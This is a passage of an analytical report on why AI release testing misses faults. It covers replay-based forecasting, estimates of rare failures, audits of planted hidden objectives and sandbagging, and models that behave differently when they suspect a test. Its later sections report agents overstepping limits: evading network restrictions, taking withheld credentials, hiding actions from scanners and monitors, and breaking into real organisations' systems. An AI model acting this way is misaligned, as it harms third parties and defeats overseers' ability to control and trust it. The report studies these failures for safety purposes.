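Once OpenAI had named the fault, it could count it, but the simulation badly mispredicted how often it would occur in a later model. GPT-5.2 showed the fault 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the rate had fallen by about 85% when it had tripled. Williams and colleagues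 accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any large difference between a fault's simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users' requests with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users' requests, so that only the requests differed.

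Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since changed the software. They give no specific cause for the error on calculator hacking. This fault involves a tool, and tools are hard to simulate, which may be relevant, but that is a guess.

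The distinction matters because the limits explanation predicts problems when requests change. A developer can repair its own software but can't collect next month's conversations today. In this study the requests changed little, perhaps because only about six weeks separated the last GPT-5.2 conversations from the first GPT-5.4 ones and the two models did similar things. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that forecasts would be as accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

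People's use of a model also changes while the model stays the same. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour changed more from week to week within one release than between one model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, so changes in users' requests may not fully explain the variation. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

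Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. When a new model runs a command that the old one never ran, there is no record of the result. Running it on a live system could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had a second model simulate the result. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some network services.

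They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. Without the extra material, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulated sessions looked real to one judge, but not that they had the right rate of misbehaviour. However, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates roughly within the error bars of the real ones.

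### Later forecasts, and forecasts by outsiders

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports smaller simulation errors for disallowed content, with a median factor of 1.2 when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations. For deception and similar faults, the median was 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. The simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, contained no calculator hacking, which is only mildly reassuring given the earlier forecast of 1.7.

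OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its methods so much since making them. It promised to make such checks a priority. Changing a faulty method is sensible, but a developer that does so with every release will never learn whether its forecasts are any good.

OpenAI's forecast for use by its own staff was more accurate. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, would more often take serious actions that a user would object to, such as deleting data without asking. When OpenAI monitored the model's use inside the company, it found increases of a similar size. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast that GPT-6 Astra would receive about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of staff tasks. OpenAI cautions that staff use differs from public use, so neither result is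 a direct forecast for customers.

Outside testers can't access a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with much older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. With the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This may be good enough to notice a large problem, but not to settle a close comparison.

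### Forecasting faults too rare to appear in the test

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that nobody has named must be more common than that to be found, because an auditor has to notice a pattern. When the researchers audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new faults, they assumed the auditor would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. Even with that generous assumption, they could rule out only new faults more common than about one in 35,000.

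By the rule of three, a developer can lower these thresholds by testing more, but halving a threshold takes twice as many tests. Other researchers have tried to estimate the rate of a rare fault without waiting for it to happen.

A model can answer the same message in different ways, for example by refusing a dangerous request 9,999 times and complying once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given message produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. A test of 1,000 messages in which nothing goes wrong still gives 1,000 values of p, some much higher than others.

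The highest values of p tend to grow in a regular way as the number of messages grows. To describe this, the researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They first convert each p into a score, which rises as p rises:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of messages that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly along a straight line:

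ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The worst of n messages will have a score that about one message in n exceeds, so S is 1/n and the formula becomes:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then put in a much larger n and convert the resulting score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Each tenfold increase in the number of messages therefore multiplies the worst message's −ln p by the same fraction. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 messages. The top one in 100 have a p of at least one in a million, and the worst has a p of one in 10,000, so −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If the pattern continues, −ln p will be about 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 messages (a p of about one in 460) and 4.1 for the worst of 100,000 (about one in 60). The developer has not seen a single failure, but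 can expect the worst of 100,000 messages to produce a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 computer-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of sample size and forecast size they tried, they did so 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50, on probabilities that range over many orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs.

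They also forecast how often a model that chose no harmful option in a small test would choose one under other instructions. They had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions, for jobs such as sales or medical assistant, and then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no set of instructions in the test had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

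A forecast based on ten scores depends a good deal on luck, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many messages as the test, while popular models receive billions of messages a day. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, although a model could reveal the same information in many other words. Above all, the method assumes that later messages come from the same source as the test messages. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt or people find new uses.

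### Estimating rare replies with an unsafe copy

To use this method, a tester needs a good estimate of p for each message, and measuring a very small p by repeated sampling takes a very large number of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by showing how much a test can miss when it draws only one reply per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five small public models trained to refuse such requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For the safest of the five models, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

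They then found a cheaper way to estimate such probabilities, which statisticians call importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity, which makes harmful replies much more common. They collect replies from the copy and correct for the fact that it misbehaves too often. The estimate from k replies is:

(1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

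Here P(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would write reply xᵢ, Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the unsafe copy would, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the real model writes a particular harmful reply once in a million attempts and the copy writes it once in a hundred. Each time the reply appears, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. In 1,000 replies from the copy it will appear about ten times, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million. A tester who took 1,000 replies from the real model would almost certainly never see it.

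In experiments, this method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies. 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and the reduction in replies was largest when the fault was rarest.

The same experiments show that an accurate estimate for one wording of a request can be useless for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of complying. A slightly different wording raised that to 19%. Testers therefore have to sample many wordings as well as many replies. When the researchers did this, using 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst results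 among the other 70%, the predictions were reliable.

The method needs the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside tester usually does not. The researchers tried it only on single replies from fairly small models that do not reason before answering. Like the method of Jones and colleagues, it also needs a grading program that can recognise the harmful reply. Both methods can extend a search to very rare examples of a known fault, but neither can discover a fault that nobody has thought of.

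### Planting a fault and looking for it

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting a fault and asking other people to search for it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in them. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began to exploit others that were described only in the documents.

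Four teams who knew nothing about this examined the model for anything worrying. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they found its hidden objective through a mixture of prompting, searching the data and studying the model's internal activity. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. Four teams are too few to measure the value of access precisely. The invented documents were also a large clue, and a fault that arose by accident might not leave one like it.

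In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI agent. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Running many investigations in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. This supports the effort explanation quite directly, since the method was the same and the extra investigations made the difference. But even the larger effort missed the objective more often than it found it, although the objective was certainly there.

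*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, extends the comparison to 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that had other models write many varied prompts. Tools for studying a model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did little to help the investigator, which had to decide when to use them and what the results meant. Behaviours that a model had learned from example conversations were much harder to find than those it had learned from documents.

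Even well-equipped testers miss some planted faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. A second team could not reliably identify these models from their answers or their internals. However, further training on just one correct solution consistently brought out the underperforming models' full ability. A tester who may only send messages to a model cannot train it, so what an audit can find depends partly on the access testers are given.

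Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers usually plant a single behaviour that affects many replies, and the auditors know there is probably something to find. A real fault may affect one reply in a million. But planted faults may also be harder to find, because researchers train their models to hide the behaviour, whereas GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was not hidden.

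### Faults that arrive with new abilities

Better methods mean that the limits of finite search no longer explain why some faults are missed. A developer with a large archive of conversations can now search for common faults without naming them first. It can also estimate how often a named fault will occur, even a rare one, though sometimes with large errors. Such a search could have found GPT-4o's flattery, since OpenAI had plenty of conversations to replay, and an auditor comparing the old and new replies would probably have noticed the extra praise. But nobody has published such a test, and in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet described the method.

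More or better testing still misses most faults that are both rare and unnamed, and many that come with a new ability. Suppose a developer gives its assistant the ability to book hotels. The assistant's old conversations include people asking for hotel recommendations, but none in which somebody lets it spend money, changes the dates halfway through and then stops replying. Testers can write such situations themselves, but they then again have to imagine what might go wrong.

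The problem eases after release, because the archive then includes real bookings that testers can replay with the next version. Replay therefore protects users least when a model is the first to offer a new ability.

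## Do models behave the same in tests as in use?

A larger or better-chosen test helps only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. Suppose an agent cheats on 10% of tasks when it thinks the work is real, but on 1% when it thinks it is being tested. A developer who runs 300 tests will estimate the cheating rate at about 1%. Running 30,000 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be far below the 10% rate in use.

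Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, and it has already spoiled some tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether an advanced model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was in a test.

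### Three ways to measure it

The simplest way to check whether a model can tell a test from real use is to show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript is from a test. This measures what the model can detect when asked, but not whether it would raise the possibility of a test unprompted. To find that out, researchers read the reasoning that many models write before answering and look for remarks about being tested.

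They can also count a wider class of reasoning, which includes any thought about how somebody will grade or monitor the work. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) calls this "metagaming", after players of tabletop games who use knowledge from outside the game. A model can do this without believing it is in a test. In one example, an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but decided to obey because it reasoned that a monitor would see the code run.

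Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, their simulated deployment and several conventional evaluations, including tests for scheming, which give a model an opportunity to deceive people or work against them.

| Source of the conversations | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
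|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

In each group of conventional tests, GPT-5.2 correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. The measures diverged widely on competition mathematics problems, which the model nearly always identified as a test when asked, although its reasoning while solving them rarely involved oversight.

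The figures for scheming depend heavily on one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. A task about evaluations naturally prompts reasoning about them, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 96% of these transcripts. Across the other scheming tests, it reasoned about oversight in about 11% of transcripts and mentioned an alignment test in about 2%. Both rates are still roughly a hundred times those in real use.

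The simulated conversations in the table are an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was answering its own users' messages. But the method also worked for the next release. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 gave a forecast of 2.7 mentions of testing per 100,000 replies, and the rate in real use was 2.2.

### What gives a test away

Many tests are easy to recognise from their format. GPT-5.2's explanations for its verdicts mostly cited obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested how much openly available models rely on such signs, using 5,733 prompts that varied the format separately from the context. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of these models scored only 0.622. One version of Llama 3.1 fell from 0.644 to 0.491, so it had probably been recognising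 little more than the layout of benchmarks.

A developer can change the format of a test fairly easily, but the task itself may also suggest to a model that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two cues. Its tests, for the UK AI Security Institute, cast a model as a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it chances to sabotage safety research. A second model played the user and made up the results of any commands. For realism, the researchers imitated the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

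They then took ordinary tasks that their colleagues had given Claude Code, ran them in the simulation, and asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most others did worse than guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage tests, often because the situation was more sensitive than anything in the real sessions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise reports that models' suspicion depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked.

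Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the models sometimes raised the possibility that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the Opus preview did so in 17.1%. The researchers acknowledge that a model might commit sabotage only when it is confident it won't be caught.

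They also argue that suspicion caused by the task may distort a test less than it seems. If a real user gave the model the same strange task, the model would be suspicious then too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This argument is good where tests and real use contain the same tasks, but weaker if the model behaves well only because it thinks somebody is watching. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data and misbehaves because it concludes that nobody is keeping records of its actions.

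### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may detect that it is being tested and still behave as it does in use. To find out whether detecting the test affects its behavior, researchers have to change whether the model detects it and keep everything else the same.

Researchers can check whether a model behaves better because it suspects a test by altering its internal activity, as Angell and colleagues did to make an unsafe copy of a model. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it suppressed internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing much less and misbehaved more. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on suspecting a test. However, a model that is less alert to suspicious content may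 also be easier to persuade to misbehave, whether or not it is being tested.

One simple way to check whether a model behaves differently in tests is to tell it that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers a model an easy chance to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" at the start cut the share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

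Fable 5.2 also looked unusually honest on the researcher's wider set of honeypots, cheating about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, it exploited the flaws. The researcher tentatively thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable honeypots. If so, a developer that relied on honeypots would greatly overestimate the improvement. However, the work took a couple of days, the one-line experiment used a single honeypot, and the researcher later dropped the original title, which called the model "very, very paranoid".

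In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in long safety tests than in similar situations in real use. In each situation, the model was acting as an agent and had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. But performance improved substantially when they told a model the test's true purpose and fell substantially when they told it a false one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. For example, an agent that meets a locked folder may look for a way round the lock if it thinks the test measures persistence,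 but will probably stop and ask if it thinks the test measures caution.

This may partly explain why one added line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2. The line described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, a strong hint about its purpose. Other studies also suggest that a model's guess about a test's purpose affects its behaviour. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. This is a correlation, and the requests themselves may have differed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports effects in both directions. A model may refuse a harmful request because it recognises a safety test, or comply because it decides the situation is hypothetical and nobody will get hurt.

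Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Only looking safer directly hides a fault, but looking more dangerous causes false alarms, and a developer that sees many of them may start to dismiss real ones.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), awareness of testing influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judging program then scored each transcript. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A model that writes "this looks like a test" and then does what it would have done anyway is much less worrying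 than one that abandons a plan to cheat because it suspects a test.

### Awareness that a model does not mention

Two of the three measures depend on models putting their reasoning into writing. Souly and colleagues found no mention of testing in GPT-5's output, but they couldn't read its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence about whether it had recognized that it was being tested.

Heidari and colleagues found an internal pattern in each of six open models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance. Yet when they gave each model 1,000 test prompts, at least 93.9% of its replies showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested. How test-like a prompt looked internally was at best weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This does not prove that the models were hiding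 anything, because a model can register a difference without using it.

A model can also act on its awareness of being tested without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints, which are harmless labels in Python code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then replaced parts of one model's reasoning until a detector found no mention of testing. The model still used type hints more in tests, by a margin of 7.0%, and in a smaller model the margin was 65.3%. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that models can act on awareness they don't mention, but not how often released models do so.

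OpenAI faced the same uncertainty with o3. In one test, the model records readings that exceed a limit and has a chance to falsify them. Late in the training that built up its abilities, o3 reasoned about oversight in 54.9% of attempts and misbehaved in 95.2%. By release, after further training, those figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned to stop writing about oversight. The written reasoning was also hard to search, because the model had begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it.

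Developers could make this worse by punishing a model for mentioning tests, since it might learn to stop mentioning them but still react to them. OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* that training cut covert misbehaviour in o3 from 13% to 0.4% across its tests. It warned that greater awareness of testing might explain some of the improvement, and urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

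### Whether realistic tests can close the gap

The results on simulated deployment favour the explanation that too little effort goes into testing. A developer with an archive of conversations can give a new model test prompts that it identifies as tests about as rarely as it does real prompts. OpenAI's simulated coding sessions also looked real to a judge. If an artificial test missed a fault in a chatbot, a more realistic one might well have exposed it, and would mainly have required computing power.

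Developers can also adjust the model instead of the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. They then changed its internal activity during a test, which made it act as it did in use. However, the method might miss test awareness that works differently from the kind they trained.

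The limits explanation is stronger where actions have real effects. Replay is convincing because real people wrote the messages, but a developer may have no record of the situation it wants to test. For example, it might want to know whether an agent with access to a company's payroll would conceal a mistake that left 300 people unpaid. If its archive contains no such case, it has to invent the company, the mistake and the angry emails. A crisis with an easy opportunity to lie is the sort of task that makes models suspect they are being tested.

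More capable models may also notice smaller flaws in a test. OpenAI's researchers spent eight rounds improving the coding simulator and its judge against each other, but a later model might still spot flaws that the judge missed. Souly and colleagues expect future models to recognise their tests more easily. Models can also start looking for tests without being trained to do so. During the part of o3's training that OpenAI studied, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks was about alignment. Models that are better at recognising tests can still misjudge their situation, however. Anthropic has found Claude disregarding evidence that it was on the real internet.

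A developer can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use only after people have begun to use the model. Hsu and Arnesen made this comparison, and they write that OpenAI is starting to track the difference. But the result for one model may not hold for the next. Telling Fable 5.1 that it was in a benchmark barely changed how often it cheated, so a developer who had measured that would have had little reason to expect the large effect on Fable 5.2.

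## Long-running agents in 2026: what release testing did not show

Bing Chat and GPT-4o failed in ordinary conversations with the public, but the most serious failures of 2026 involved agents working alone for hours or days, either in companies' internal use or during cybersecurity tests. Some of the models were already products or soon would be. To measure the most a model could do, though, the cybersecurity testers had switched off safeguards that customers' versions include. These cases are a poor guide to how often customers will meet such behaviour, but they are better evidence about release testing, because the models ignored limits that developers' tests had suggested they would mostly respect.

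### What a 24-hour review missed

Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as an agent once evaluations during training looked good enough. For Claude Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour round of testing before allowing this. According to Anthropic, security specialists pressed the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. Anthropic also replayed a week of real prompts from its coding agents. These checks revealed some faults, such as a tendency to claim credit for steps the model had made up.

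Release testing did not reveal how recklessly the model could act in long sessions on networked computers. Once staff were using early versions, one version published internal technical material against its user's wishes. Another, asked to stop one evaluation job, shut down everyone's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. Early versions also obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with versions that it later improved.

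Some of these failures were too rare for a quick review to catch reliably. In its monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, so a tester randomly sampling the same use would need at least 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing one. Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, so the same chance of seeing one would require more than three million sessions.

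The replayed prompts came from real use, but staff had written them for less capable models. Staff gave Mythos Preview wider access and checked on it less often because it was more reliable. This change in use probably helps explain why the replay missed the problem.

Anthropic did have a warning during training. In about one in 2,000 practice tasks, the model tried to get past network restrictions to download data that would let it skip the work. The company found such cheating worrying but could not tell how it would carry over to real use.

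Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with a model's system card, describes a test of the company's alignment audit, a search for signs that a model does not act as its developer intends. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs in code, but only after working through several sessions that shared a memory file. Audits had detected the misaligned models in three earlier exercises, but this one missed the fault. Monitoring of the model's work caught it. Anthropic concludes that an assessment generally cannot cover every situation a model might encounter.

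### OpenAI's long-running model

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff used the model under monitoring.

Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its instructions were to report the results of a programming contest only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and hid what it was doing from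 a security scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged that those they missed were minor.

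That judgement may be generous, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. It also found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, which is better evidence than the replay. But it published no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

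OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need staged release. This is true of any model, but it does not fully explain this case. OpenAI had built a model to persist for days, and its existing evaluations did not show what that persistence would lead to. Someone could have asked beforehand what such a model would do when a restriction blocked its goal. Anthropic had described similar conduct in April, though OpenAI has not said exactly when its own incidents took place.

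### Whether monitoring is enough

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) reach a conclusion close to OpenAI's in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They accept that testing before release is necessary, but argue that control of a model should centre on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to keep using it.

Monitoring can stop a bad action without removing the tendency behind it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". OpenAI partly addressed this problem by retraining its model as well as monitoring it.

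Anthropic thinks part of the cause lies in flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Some of these rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve without it. To see how much this matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. It later tested the model in a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did.

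If flawed environments are a cause, Anthropic's checking of them was partly at fault. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for some kind of problem. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. More checking of the training material, rather than of the finished model, would have helped here.

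Pausing a model also cannot undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry on GitHub, but other competitors had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but leaking a customer database or a security flaw could.

### Anthropic's four incidents

The OpenAI breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The same outside partner had built every exercise. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

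Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. The model used access details from one of them to enter a real company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, and copied and changed user records. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut down automatically, and then broke into an unrelated organisation's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried repeatedly to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work because of another configuration mistake, and the model went on to break into an outside organisation's machine.

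In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. The company later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. In its fuller investigation, it blamed two faults that it calls recklessness and biased reasoning. A reckless model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm, and a model with biased reasoning interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

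The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. In about 88% of these re-runs, up from 11%, it wrote that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only telling the model outright that it had reached the public internet reliably stopped that plan, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of those re-runs.

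Another experiment helps explain why short tests can miss such behaviour. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs, but it stopped in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. OpenAI likewise found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks. A tester who stops after a few steps therefore sees only how the model behaves soon after receiving its instructions. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a 24-hour review could not have completed the longest one, however many computers it used.

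Biased reasoning can also cause a monitor to fail. Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the incidents reliably.

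Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults and reported them in its system cards. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Yet in June Anthropic described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". It later admitted that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

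### A test built from the incidents

Before the summer, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It had, however, tested models on impossible coding tasks since Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview had cheated on those less than earlier models had.

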